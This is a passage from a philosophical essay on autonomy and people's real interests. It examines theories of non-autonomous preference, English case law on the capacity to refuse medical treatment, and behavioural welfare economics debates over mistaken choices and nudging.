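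Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice *towards that person* caused it in the right sort of way. The hungry wife wants to eat last because the people around her have always treated her unfairly. Nobody wronged the fox, so he isn't a victim, though his preference may be silly. Enoch says the case would be different if the fox had a right to the grapes and Aesop had moved them out of reach.

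The injustice must also matter *as* an injustice. A kidnapper locks a man in a room with a piano for years, and the man comes to love playing. The kidnapping caused that love, but Enoch doesn't think this makes it less autonomous. He does think that a graver injustice, or one that played a bigger part, takes away more autonomy. A person can also take a preference that an injustice made less autonomous and later make it her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

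Clare's case shows how much Enoch's proposal depends on a view of justice. She stopped wanting to be a priest because her Church doesn't ordain women. The secular observer thinks this is plain discrimination, so by Enoch's proposal her wish to be a nun is not fully autonomous. The believer thinks that God reserved the priesthood for men and that the Church wronged nobody, so at worst she is like the fox in the fable of the sour grapes. The two disagree even though they agree about every event in Clare's life and everything that passed through her mind. Enoch's definition is therefore moralised, and it has the same drawback as Nozick's account of voluntary choice.

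Enoch concedes that a full account of which preferences are autonomous would need a full theory of injustice. He accepts this because he sees no reason to stay morally neutral about what autonomy requires, and he thinks we can settle most cases by pointing to obvious injustices, without a controversial theory. That is reasonable in the hungry wife's case if Enoch's readers are the ones applying the definition, but it might not satisfy her husband, who thinks the custom is perfectly just.

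The phrase "in the right sort of way" also leaves room for disagreement. Suppose a landlord illegally evicted the novice's family when she was six, and the nuns took them in for a year. She loved it there. The believer will compare the eviction to the kidnapping and the convent to the piano. The secular observer may say that the injustice had frightened her, and that she clung to the first people who were kind to her. Enoch says we often know the irrelevant kind of cause when we see it, but the believer and the secular observer will disagree about whether the eviction is one.

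A critic might also worry that on a demanding theory of justice hardly any preference would be autonomous. Enoch accepts that many might be less than fully autonomous, but says this would be a fact about politics and not a fault in his theory. An observer who accepts this should apply it consistently. If unequal treatment of women taints Clare's vocation, it may also taint the ambitions of an accountant who wanted to be an engineer until her teachers laughed at her.

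His proposal is in one respect gentler than it sounds, because he faults how others treated Clare, not her judgment. He also distinguishes two kinds of autonomy: living by commitments that are one's own, and having the final say, which he calls sovereignty. Clare's wish might fall short of the first, but a bishop who barred her from the convent would still violate the second.

### Saying outright what is good for people

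Each of these theorists either uses some standard of what is good or just or, like Elster, misses cases that others find obvious. Gilabert, in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, thinks theorists should use such a standard without apology. On his view, "in a person's real interest" means "good for her", and some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

Gilabert distinguishes two meanings of "interest". Tony's taking an interest in becoming a firefighter is a fact about his mind, but whether becoming one is *in* his interest is a separate question. Gilabert thinks that tests like Geuss's, based on what people would want with perfect knowledge or in freedom, blur this difference. They may give us evidence of what is good for Tony, but they don't explain what makes it good. The same applies to the full-information accounts. He argues that we often change what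 we want because we notice that something else is better for us, and would have been better even while we didn't want it.

Gilabert's main example is work. Workers, he says, have interests in deciding things for themselves, developing their abilities, cooperating with others, caring about other people, understanding the world, thinking well of themselves, and making a living. Many jobs under capitalism serve these interests badly. People put up with such jobs partly because of widely told stories, such as that anyone who works hard will do well, or that work is only a way to earn money and fulfilment belongs elsewhere. He thinks these stories contain errors. So the contented accountant who lives for her weekends, whom the secular observer has treated as free throughout, may be mistaken about her own interests.

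The convent does rather well on several of these counts. The sisters cooperate, look after people, and mostly think their work worth doing. But it does badly on letting them decide things for themselves, at least after the vows. The list doesn't specify how much of one good makes up for the loss of another, which is what the observers are arguing about.

Gilabert cites the philosopher Brad Hooker's method for deciding whether something belongs on such a list. We imagine two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of the thing in question, and ask which is better for the person living it. Everyone will give the same answer about freedom from toothache. But a believer will pick the life with more prayer, while a secular observer will judge the two lives equally good, or perhaps think the one with more prayer is worse because some of its time is wasted.

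One fear is that people who claim to know others' real interests will start running their lives. McCoy (2014), in *"False Consciousness" and Democracy*, quotes the philosopher Michael Rosen, who asks what entitles such observers to think they stand at "the vantage-point of truth and enlightenment". McCoy also reports Connolly's useful point that a person always needs something *in order to* do or become something else. No one objects to the claim that a child needs calcium to grow strong bones. A theorist who says that the novice needs an independent income should likewise have to say what it would let her do or become. She can then tell him whether she wants that.

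Gilabert answers the fear that theorists will decide people's interests for them by counting self-determination among the things that are good for people, and adds that they have a right to it in any case. People also tend to know their own good better than outsiders do. He would give workers real opportunities for better jobs without forcing anyone to take them, and he wants philosophers to offer their views about well-being as hypotheses for everyone to discuss. Whether free discussion could justify those views to the people concerned is a further question. He also thinks that believing in objective goods should make a critic humbler, because she has to admit that she may be wrong about them, while someone who thinks her good is whatever she wants can end any argument by saying "I am doing what I want". That is true of a modest critic, but an arrogant one will be sure that he has the facts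 right.

His way of putting it still has an advantage over the impersonation that Berlin feared. If a father tells his daughter that her real self doesn't want to enter the convent, he can dismiss any answer she gives as coming from the wrong self. If he tells her that she wants to enter it and that it will be bad for her, he may be equally mistaken, but she can ask him why he thinks so and argue with the answer.

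## Can a court assess a person's capacity to decide without assessing the decision?

Doctors can argue with a patient who refuses an operation, but if she will die without it, they soon need to know whether they have to obey her. In England and Wales, that depends on her *decision-making capacity*, the legal ability to make a particular decision for herself. If she has it, she may refuse treatment however foolish the refusal, and she doesn't have to justify it to anyone, according to the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015). If she lacks it, that court can decide for her in her best interests.

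Judges therefore have to assess real patients as the two observers have been assessing the novice, and Parliament has told judges not to rely on their own opinion of the patient's choice.

### Four abilities and a cause

Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision for herself if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate her decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way. She needs to retain it only briefly, and she counts as understanding it if she can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures. This wording was still in force in August 2026.

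Mr Justice MacDonald sets out the other main rules in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), a judgment about a woman who refused dialysis. A court must assume that an adult has capacity until somebody shows that she probably doesn't. It cannot treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. Her inability must also be caused by an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, her mind or brain. An appeal judge had warned courts to look for the inability before looking for its cause, because a judge who starts from a diagnosis may accept a loose connection between the diagnosis and the inability.

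Under the causal rule, nobody could use the Act to keep a mentally healthy novice out of the convent, however badly she reasoned. If she did have a mental disorder, the observers could still check most of the four abilities without discussing the merits of convent life. They could explain the vow of obedience to her, ask her to repeat it in her own words, and ask again later to see whether she remembered it.

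"Weigh" is more difficult, because people often say someone hasn't weighed a thing when they mean she has given it too little weight. Suppose the novice knows her mother will be heartbroken and is going anyway. Her aunt may say the novice hasn't weighed her mother's feelings. On MacDonald's reading of the Act, the aunt is wrong if the novice can take those feelings into account. How much they count is up to the novice, and she may decide they count for nothing.

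### The man who wanted to keep both feet

Mr Justice Thorpe decided *Re C* in 1993, before the Act existed. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a comment in a Singapore law journal, recounts the facts. C was 68, had paranoid schizophrenia, and had lived in Broadmoor, a secure hospital, for almost thirty years. A surgeon found that his foot was gangrenous and thought he would soon die unless his leg was amputated below the knee. With less drastic treatment, his chance of survival was 15 percent at best. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He let the surgeon cut away the dead tissue, which removed the immediate danger, and then asked the court to forbid an amputation.

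Thorpe found that C understood and remembered what the doctors had told him, believed it "in his own way", and had made a clear choice. He granted an injunction barring the hospital from amputating, then or later, without C's written consent (*Patient can refuse treatment*, The Independent, 1993).

Thorpe had no statutory phrase "use or weigh" to apply, but he was plainly testing whether C grasped the facts, not how much C valued a foot. Two judges who disagreed about whether life with one leg is worth living could both have used his test, though they might have differed over the word "believed". An independent psychiatrist, whose evidence Thorpe preferred, thought that C did not really believe he might die but was still able to decide. C had delusions of persecution, but the psychiatrist found no sign that C blamed his doctors for the gangrene.

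C's own psychiatrist was sure that he could not decide. Thorpe rejected her view partly because nobody had told her that the danger had receded, and he thought her expectation of C's death had influenced her assessment of his mind. The surgery had changed C's foot and left his schizophrenia as it was, so it should have made little difference to whether he could understand an amputation. (One psychiatrist's mistake doesn't show how common such mistakes are, for which we need surveys of assessors.)

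English judges had also made the consequences of a decision part of the test for capacity. In *Re T*, a year earlier, Lord Donaldson said that doctors should ask whether a patient's capacity had fallen below the level needed for a refusal of that importance. T had signed a form refusing a blood transfusion under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, and the Court of Appeal upheld the doctors' right to give her blood.

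It makes sense to check capacity more carefully when a mistake could be fatal, but Lord Donaldson measured a decision's importance by the risk to life and health. A devout Jehovah's Witness may think that accepting blood is a graver decision than refusing it, and by her standard the patients who accept it should face the harder test. The sections of the 2005 Act that define capacity don't make the test stricter for graver decisions, although a judge who knows that the patient will die may find it hard not to do so.

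According to *The Right to Choose*, *Re C* was the only case in a line going back to 1989 in which the court decided that the patient had capacity. This pattern doesn't prove that the judges were biased, because hospitals seldom go to court about patients who are obviously able to decide.

### The woman who had lost her sparkle

The woman in the dialysis case, whom the court also called C, took sixty paracetamol tablets with champagne in September 2015. She survived with damage to her liver and kidneys and needed dialysis three times a week. In November her liver specialist gave her kidneys an 85 to 95 percent chance of recovering, though he thought the chance would drop below 20 percent if they had not recovered within three months. She refused to continue dialysis.

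She was about fifty. She had left several husbands when their money ran low, and her daughters said that her life had always revolved around her looks, men and possessions. She did not want to be poor, ugly or old, and she thought she was too old to get back what she called her "sparkle". She also found the treatment painful and exhausting, and dreaded lifelong dialysis. Her daughters loved her but saw her faults clearly, and they supported her decision.

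Two psychiatrists thought the patient could not use or weigh her prognosis. They believed she had closed her mind to the possibility of recovery, probably because of a personality disorder. One of them also cited, as evidence that she lacked capacity, her apparent inability to put herself in her daughters' place or weigh how her death would affect them. This comes close to complaining that she was selfish, and a person can be selfish and still have the capacity to decide.

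MacDonald found that the hospital had not proved its case. On some days the patient had dismissed her prognosis, but on others she said she knew she could get better and didn't want to. In September she had refused dialysis and then accepted it after a long conversation about her chances. The doctors' forecasts had also been less consistently hopeful than the psychiatrists assumed. The day before one of her refusals, a doctor had told her nobody could predict how long she would take to recover. MacDonald thought one of the psychiatrists had set the standard too high by looking for a "balanced, nuanced" position.

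So MacDonald asked whether she could take in the facts and connect them with what she wanted, without judging what she wanted. He doesn't seem to have done this out of sympathy with her wishes. When he considered whether her behaviour came from a disorder or from her character, he described the second possibility as a stubborn person with "unpalatable and highly egocentric views". A judge who worked backwards from that opinion of her values would probably have ordered the dialysis.

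MacDonald settled whether the patient had capacity by going through what she had said to her doctors, her daughters and others. Someone might object that he worked backwards from a different value, since he quotes John Stuart Mill on the individual's sovereignty over her own body and mind. But Mill's principle explains why a court should obey a patient who has capacity, and it doesn't show that this patient had it.

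The case gives less reason to think that different people would reach the same result when applying the test. MacDonald himself called it finely balanced and said that a number of reasonable interpretations were possible. A patient who gives her prognosis no weight may say exactly the same thing as a patient who is unable to weigh it. An official visitor asked this woman whether she would still refuse dialysis if she knew she would get better, and she said yes, which is an answer either kind of patient could give. It might have been more useful to ask about something she cared about, such as whether she would have dialysis if it would give her back her house, her business and the face she had at thirty-five. A yes would have shown that she could weigh the outcome of treatment, and that she did not want the outcome the doctors were offering.

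### The woman who would not eat

E, the patient in *A Local Authority v E*, was 32 and had studied to be a doctor. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v E & Others* (2012) reports that she had severe anorexia and several other conditions, had eaten no solid food for over a year, and had taken in no calories for two months. She was not trying to die, but she did not want to be force-fed, partly because it reminded her of childhood sexual abuse. Her parents and care team had agreed to let her die in comfort. Her local authority then asked the Court of Protection to look into her case.

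In a passage quoted in Mental Health Law Online's *Re E* (2012), Mr Justice Peter Jackson says he found that E lacked capacity and that it was in her best interests to be fed against her wishes. The case summary *Re E (Medical Treatment)* puts her chance of full recovery at 20 to 30 percent, and only after at least a year of tube feeding under physical or chemical restraint. Jackson called the considerations for and against feeding her "almost exactly in equilibrium", as Outer Temple Chambers reports. He had to weigh them only because he had found that E lacked capacity; otherwise, her refusal would have settled the matter.

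Jackson accepted that E could understand and remember the information, but held that her fear of gaining weight made her unable to weigh the case for eating. The Act's Code of Practice similarly describes anorexia as a compulsion not to eat that may be too strong for the person to ignore.

E's fear of gaining weight sounds like a fault in her reasoning, but one could also say that she valued not gaining weight more than staying alive, terrible as that value would be. The dialysis patient cared more about her "sparkle" than about staying alive. She had earlier refused a cancer drug because it made her fat, and no one seems to have questioned her capacity then. Both women had a recognised disorder, so a diagnosis doesn't explain why E's fear counts as a fault in reasoning and the other woman's vanity as an outlook.

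A better explanation would be that the fear of gaining weight had overpowered other things E cared about. If she wanted to live and practise medicine, made plans to eat, and then found each time that she couldn't, she was failing by her own standards. Both our observers could accept that as evidence. But suppose a woman with anorexia says calmly, year after year, that she would rather die than be heavier. A judge needs evidence other than her refusal to eat to find that she can't weigh the reasons for eating. Otherwise any refusal would prove incapacity, and nobody with severe anorexia could validly refuse food.

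### Lucy and Roger

Freyenhagen and O'Shea use the case of a woman they call Lucy to argue against normatively neutral accounts of autonomy, under which we may judge a person only by standards she does or would accept. Lucy has had anorexia for years and is close to organ failure. She is lucid, but she feels too fat, doubts that she is as ill as the doctors say, and dreads gaining weight more than dying. Thinness has become part of who she thinks she is. Their other main example is Roger, who has schizophrenia and believes that he is God. He refuses medicine for his diabetes because he thinks an immortal being can't die of it.

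Both cases draw on real patients. A woman in one study of anorexia said she "wasn't really bothered about dying, as long as I died thin". Freyenhagen and O'Shea think it is clear that neither Lucy nor Roger can make these decisions autonomously, and argue that a neutral account can't explain why. They make a similar point about severe depression, in which a person may understand every fact about her future but not care about any of it.

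Somebody with schizophrenia may be quite able to choose her clothes or refuse an amputation, so a defender of neutrality who excluded everyone with a mental disorder would exclude too many people. The rule would also be useless in most disputes about capacity, which concern people who already have a diagnosis, and it would discriminate against them. Under the United Nations disability convention, states must recognise the legal capacity of disabled people on an equal basis with others, and disability can never justify depriving anyone of liberty.

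Excluding disorder would not even be neutral, because doctors use norms to decide what a disorder is. One diagnostic manual's signs of a personality disorder include "undue preoccupation with productivity" at the expense of pleasure and relationships. The believer might see this sign in an ambitious accountant, while the secular observer might see it in a superior who never takes a day off. Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder, and Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "delusions of reformism". The Act is less crude because it requires an inability as well as an impairment, but it still relies on doctors to identify the impairment.

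The defender could instead test how a person decides. Freyenhagen and O'Shea consider four such tests and argue that Lucy passes all of them, even in combination.

The woman with anorexia is consistent, because she ranks thinness above everything else and acts accordingly. Roger is consistent too, because his refusal follows logically from his belief that he is God. The woman's choice also expresses her enduring identity, because she would say that if she were cured, she would no longer be herself.

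John Christman's test of history, which asks whether a person would reject a value on learning where it came from, doesn't exclude Lucy either. She might discover in therapy that she began starving herself in response to overbearing parents, and that a patriarchal society taught her to admire thin women. She might then be grateful to have found one thing that her parents couldn't control.

That leaves compulsion, which the Code of Practice relies on. Freyenhagen and O'Shea give the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could not do otherwise. Even if he really was unable to renounce his writings, his refusal was hardly less his own. We need to distinguish his compulsion from Lucy's, and they think we can do so only by using norms that Lucy may not share.

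Luther did not wish he could recant, so his case is not comparable to that of a patient who hates her compulsion and wants to be rid of it. A neutral test can handle that patient's case. The argument applies to cases like Lucy's, in which the person endorses whatever is driving her.

Roger seems a weaker case against neutrality than Lucy. An assessor who says he is wrong must hold him to a standard of evidence he rejects, so the assessment isn't normatively neutral. But the believer and the secular observer would both say that Roger isn't God, and that his mistake is why he refuses insulin. A test for plain factual mistakes could therefore be value-neutral between them. It would also apply to part of Lucy's case, because a doctor can show her that her organs are failing. If she then accepts every fact and still prefers death to food, an assessor can object only to her values.

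A determined defender of neutrality may accept this and conclude that such a Lucy is autonomous after all. Freyenhagen and O'Shea reply that the defender would then need to explain why we should respect a self-destructive choice. Mill's liberalism doesn't explain this, because he protected only people "in the maturity of their faculties", and whether Lucy is one of them is in dispute. A stricter rule against interfering with anyone who harms only herself isn't neutral, since some people think human dignity limits what a person may do to herself. French judges took that view when they upheld a ban on dwarf-throwing against the wishes of a man who earned his living by it.

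Freyenhagen and O'Shea admit that their judgment of these cases rests mainly on intuition. Their argument therefore can't force anyone to give up neutrality, but it does show what someone who keeps it must accept. They prefer to let some values in openly, with safeguards, despite the drawbacks of doing so. They also think judges already let values in, despite what judges say about respecting irrational choices. An American capacity test based on court decisions, for example, treats the belief that nothing matters except thinness as a distortion of reality.

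### Can depression fail a neutral test?

Radoilska (2011), in *Autonomy and Depression*, tries to avoid both problems. She begins with Kerrie Wooltorton, a 26-year-old woman with a personality disorder and possibly depression, who had drunk antifreeze nine times and accepted treatment each time. In 2007 Wooltorton wrote a statement refusing treatment if she did it again. It said that if she called an ambulance, it would be because she wanted comfort and did not want to die alone. She drank antifreeze a tenth time and brought the statement to the hospital. The doctors judged that she had capacity and let her die, and a coroner upheld their decision.

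Radoilska thinks that value-neutral tests can lead doctors, in the name of autonomy, to honour a choice that isn't autonomous. She also rejects the obvious repair of requiring a patient's choice to accord with a value such as self-respect. A choice would then deserve protection because it was good, and the fact that the patient made it would add nothing.

Radoilska's own solution depends on how a person relates to their motives. Normally we make a motive our own by identifying with it, but she argues that this works only if we see something good in acting on it. She thinks that people with depression can identify with something they secretly resent. Borrowing from Freud, she imagines a wife who learns that her husband is unfaithful. The wife is afraid to confront him, so she persuades herself that she has become dull and that he is right to look elsewhere. She keeps her good opinion of him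 by coming to despise herself. For Radoilska, actions that come from this self-contempt are no more the wife's own than actions done under threat, even if the wife endorses them.

This fits some cases of depression very well. Radoilska quotes the writer Andrew Solomon, who lay in bed crying because he was too frightened to take a shower, even though he knew that showers aren't frightening and the fear seemed idiotic to him. An assessor can conclude that the fear was overriding his own judgment without taking a view on whether he should shower.

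It is harder to keep values out of the wife's case. Radoilska says the wife takes "inappropriate responsibility" for her misfortune, which assumes that the husband is to blame. Most of us would agree, but suppose a sister blames herself after the superior humiliates her in front of the others. The secular observer will think she is like the wife, while the believer may see humility. Because the resentment is supposed to be hidden, the sister can't refute the secular observer by saying she feels none.

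A patient might also refuse treatment because she expects death to end her pain, and she would then see something good in refusing. We don't know enough about Wooltorton to say whether this was true of her. This solution also wouldn't clearly exclude Lucy, who is devoted to thinness and shows no sign of secretly loathing it.

### Saying that the values are disordered

In *Why Disorder Matters*, a chapter of her book on values in capacity law, Auckland (2024) suggests that when assessors find that a patient lacks capacity, their real reason may sometimes be a belief that illness has distorted her values, so that she doesn't authentically want what she is asking for. Auckland argues that people who act on disordered values are often, but not always, acting inauthentically. A person might know that a belief came from her illness and still endorse it.

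On that view, Lucy could be autonomous, and the origin of her values is a reason to investigate but doesn't settle whether she is. The view gives an assessor no guidance if the illness is also producing the endorsement. Auckland acknowledges that such judgments have a weak conceptual basis, and she thinks this makes it essential to make them explicit.

In a case like E's, a judge who followed this advice would find that the patient couldn't weigh the information, and would add that her dread of food came from her illness and that she would disown it if she were well. Her lawyer could then ask for the evidence, which might include what she wrote about food before she was ill or what she said in the months when she was eating.

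## Can economists identify mistaken choices without their own view of what is good?

Economists also have to decide which choices to take at face value, usually for thousands of people they have never met. If everybody in an office prefers full-fat milk, a welfare economist will recommend full-fat milk for the office fridge, even if she prefers another kind herself. Thoma (2021) gives this example in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* and calls this deference to people's own views an "anti-paternalist" ideal. Economists may defer because they think that a person's good consists in getting what she wants, that she is the best judge of it, or that they owe her this respect even when she is wrong.

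An outline of Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) lists three premises that the economist Douglas Bernheim identified behind using choice to measure welfare. They are that each person is the best judge of her own well-being, that coherent and stable preferences govern her judgments, and that those preferences guide her choices. If all three are true, an economist can learn what is good for a buyer by watching what she buys.

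Experiments have made the second premise hard to believe. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes one from 1990 in which experimenters gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much they would sell it for. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, but the median value of a mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

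In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than if they chose after lunch. This was true whatever time of day the snack would arrive.

Some inconsistent choices have a right answer. Households often fail to buy from the cheapest of several suppliers of identical energy, and Infante and colleagues accept that an economist can reasonably call this a mistake, since anyone can rank the tariffs by price. But there is no similar way to rank an apple against a Mars bar.

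### Ranking only what people choose consistently

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, which appeared in its final form in 2009, proposed a way to keep choice as the measure of welfare. They describe a choice situation as a pair, (X, d). X is the set of options, such as fruit and cake. The *ancillary condition*, d, is a feature of the situation, such as the order of the dishes, that may affect what a person picks but that the economist doesn't treat as part of what she gets. C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation, and G is the collection of situations that the economist allows to count. Their main definition is:

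x P* y if and only if, for every (X, d) in G with both x and y in X, y is not in C(X, d).

In other words, x ranks above y if she never chooses y when she could have x.

This ranking can't be circular. Bernheim and Rangel assume that G includes at least one situation for every finite set of options and that she always chooses something. If fruit ranked above cake, cake above a tart, and the tart above fruit, she would still have to choose one when offered all three. But ranking below another option means never being chosen when that option is available, and each of the three would rank below another, so she could not choose any of them. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other ranking that never overrules a choice in G makes fewer distinctions than theirs.

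Suppose a cafeteria customer, Nora, chooses fruit when it is placed first, cake when cake is placed first, and never the liquorice. If an economist counts her choices under both arrangements, fruit and cake each rank above liquorice, but neither ranks above the other, because Nora sometimes chooses each when both are available. If the economist excludes the cake-first arrangement as suspect, fruit ranks above cake, because Nora chose fruit in the arrangement that remains. Excluding the fruit-first arrangement instead puts cake above fruit. Both rankings rest entirely on Nora's own choices, and her behaviour is the same in each case.

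The economist can also affect the result earlier, when she decides what belongs in X and what belongs in d. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A red car is still red when a planner picks it for you, so its colour is part of the option. The person who picks it does change, so that belongs in the ancillary condition. They present this as one sensible way to draw the line and allow economists to draw it elsewhere. The test works quite well for cars, but a woman who wants to choose her own husband may see the same man as a different option if her parents chose him.

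### Which choice was the mistake?

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood her options, not because an economist disliked what she chose. She might have been inattentive, forgotten something relevant, misjudged the consequences or learned too slowly from experience. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. An economist doesn't need a theory of the good life to conclude that these visitors weren't choosing to walk into oncoming traffic.

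Evidence of this kind could settle Nora's case. Suppose a large cake stand hides the fruit whenever the cake comes first. A dietician who wants everyone to eat less sugar and a baker who doesn't could both agree to ignore the choices she made when she couldn't see the fruit. They should also agree to ignore her fruit-first choices if something hides the cake in that arrangement. If each arrangement hides one of the foods, they need a third in which she can see both, such as a printed menu, and she might choose either food from it.

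A mistake is harder to identify if Nora sees both dishes, knows what is in them and tends to take the nearer one. The dietician may say that she overlooks her health when the cake is nearer, while the baker may answer that she overlooks how much she likes cake when the fruit is. Everyone ignores something when choosing lunch, and we can't determine from a brain scan how much thought about her health is enough.

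The economist can also bring in a view about diet through the questions she asks. She might test whether Nora knows how many calories the cake contains, find that she guessed 200 when the answer is 600, and call choosing it a mistake. But Nora may also have chosen an apple expecting it to be crisp and got a mealy one. If nobody tests what she expected of the apple, the economist will find mistakes only in her choices of cake. To address this, the dietician and the baker could each write half of the questions and put all of them to Nora after every choice. They might still disagree about how wrong she has to be before they throw a choice out.

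The snack experiment shows why testing both choices matters. If the snack will arrive in the late afternoon, a worker who chooses while hungry may predict how he will feel better than one who has just had lunch, who may underestimate how much he will want the Mars bar. A dietician might still assume that the hungry worker was the one making the mistake. If the snack will arrive after lunch, the hungry worker is more likely to be wrong. Researchers could check these forecasts without a view about diet, but a worker who forecasts his hunger perfectly still has to decide how much it matters compared with his health.

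Evidence may not show which choice is mistaken when a person changes her mind as the moment approaches. On Monday Nora orders fruit for Friday, but on Friday she wants cake. Some people would trust Monday's choice because she made it away from temptation, and others would trust Friday's because only then could she properly appreciate the cake. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice can't settle which view is right. Asking Nora on Sunday which choice she wants us to respect doesn't help either, because she is away from the cake then too.

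They would let economists treat a situation as provisionally suspect when "reasonable people may tend to agree" that it makes thinking clearly hard. Anyone who disagreed could put the discarded choices back and see whether the conclusion changed. This is a good safeguard if the economist publishes both results. In Nora's case, however, the two results would be "fruit is better" and "we can't tell", and a reader would still have to decide whether to accept the economist's reason for discarding her choice of cake.

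The method also needs more choices than most people make about the things that matter most to them. Nora buys lunch every day, but the novice enters the convent only once. An economist could ask the novice about her decision in the chapel and again in her mother's kitchen. If she wanted to enter the convent when asked in the chapel but not when asked in the kitchen, Bernheim and Rangel's definition would rank neither life above the other. The believer and the secular observer would then disagree about which setting had distracted her, with the believer blaming the kitchen and the secular observer blaming the chapel.

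### Looking for the preference underneath

Many behavioural economists assume that a person has a consistent preference hidden by her errors, and they try to identify it by removing those errors. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this *preference purification*.

In one version, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model to her answers that includes two supposed biases, a special dislike of losses and a tendency to give probabilities the wrong weight. He then sets both biases to zero and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

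A patient might say she would take ten more years of life for certain over an even chance of 25 years or immediate death. If each year counts equally, the gamble is worth 12.5 years on average. A doctor using the model might explain her refusal this way: she treats a 50 percent chance like a 38 percent chance, so the gamble is worth only 9.5 years to her. Once the doctor corrects the 38 to 50, the model recommends the gamble she refused.

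If she really thought her chance was 38 percent, which somebody could have found out by asking her, the correction is fair. But she may have known it was 50 percent and cared more about avoiding the worst outcome, in which case the doctor has treated her caution as a mistake about the odds. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist*, objects to this kind of correction partly because it imposes neutrality towards risk. The economists may have meant only to help the patient pursue her own goals, but the correction requires a view about how cautious a sensible person should be.

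Infante and colleagues object to purification more generally, because they think it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell gives it bad information or fails to carry out its decisions. Psychologists have found many processes that make people choose inconsistently, but that doesn't show that removing those processes would leave a consistent chooser. As the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out, rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

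To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, and he feels inclined to take whatever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choices could therefore depend on the layout of the counter, just as Joe's do.

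This argument seems right about cake, and probably about larger choices where the options are about equally good. It is weaker where the facts favour one option, because SuperReasoner would not choose a prominently displayed dish that he knew was poisoned. So the argument shows that inconsistency alone is not evidence of a mistake, but it doesn't refute every claim that someone chose by mistake.

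*The econ within or the econ above* argues that defenders of purification don't need to assume a rational agent inside each person if they rely on structural rather than procedural rationality. Roughly, procedural rationality concerns how well a person reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist could then say that the values of $7.12 and $3.12 don't fit together, without claiming that the student privately knows the right price. But the student could make them fit by raising the lower figure, lowering the higher one or choosing a figure in between, and consistency alone doesn't determine which change to make.

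*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement among economists to a choice between two principles. Some economists require the preferences that count for welfare to be the same in every context, while others keep to *consumer sovereignty*, the principle of deferring to the consumer's own choices. When Nora's choices change with the layout, an economist who insists on a single answer about what she prefers has to overrule some of them.

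### Better off, as judged by whom?

The dispute matters in practice because governments and employers use inconsistencies like Nora's to steer people. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended changes, such as putting the fruit first, that influence people without removing any option. They said the aim was to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves".

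Sunstein (2017) separates easy cases from hard ones in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages, which he welcomes. Ted wants to stop smoking but can't until horrible pictures on the packets help him quit. Both men wanted the result beforehand, so the dietician and the baker would easily agree that the nudge helped each man by his own standards.

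Thomas is less sure what he wants. He is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, but he refuses if she advises against it and stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be content either way. The doctor therefore can't use Thomas's judgment to decide which advice to give, and Sunstein says there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning a direct inquiry into what would be good for Thomas.

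He argues that people's own judgments still limit what a nudger may do. Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer moves the salad to the front. She then eats salad and enjoys that too. If she had disliked the salad, the change would have failed the test. This test rules out some bad nudges, but it would let the baker move the cakes back the next week, provided Gretchen enjoyed them too.

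In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), the economist Robert Sugden replied that even Thomas's contentment depends on the setting. In the paper, Thomas agrees to the operation and then, shortly before it, reads a website that stresses the risks. He may now wish he had refused. We can't use his judgment to choose the setting in which he should decide, since that judgment changes with the setting. Sugden thinks Thaler and Sunstein therefore need the hidden preferences that he and his colleagues had criticised.

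Sunstein also suggests finding out what informed people usually select when they have to choose actively. That might be a reasonable guide to pension plans, if most people want roughly the same thing from a pension. It would be a poor guide to the novice's choice, because very few informed women enter convents. An observer who relied on it would treat her choice as evidence of a mistake just because it was unusual.

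Sunstein and Sugden also disagreed about how many people resemble Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden pointed out that the question began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He preferred to look at how many people use devices that restrain them. A British betting firm gave its 2.7 million online users a "panic button" to lock themselves out of their accounts, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if no one used it twice, that would be under 6 percent of users in a year. But gamblers who want to stop may be the least likely to press the button, so the low figure doesn't show that the rest are happy with their gambling.

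### Bernheim's defence

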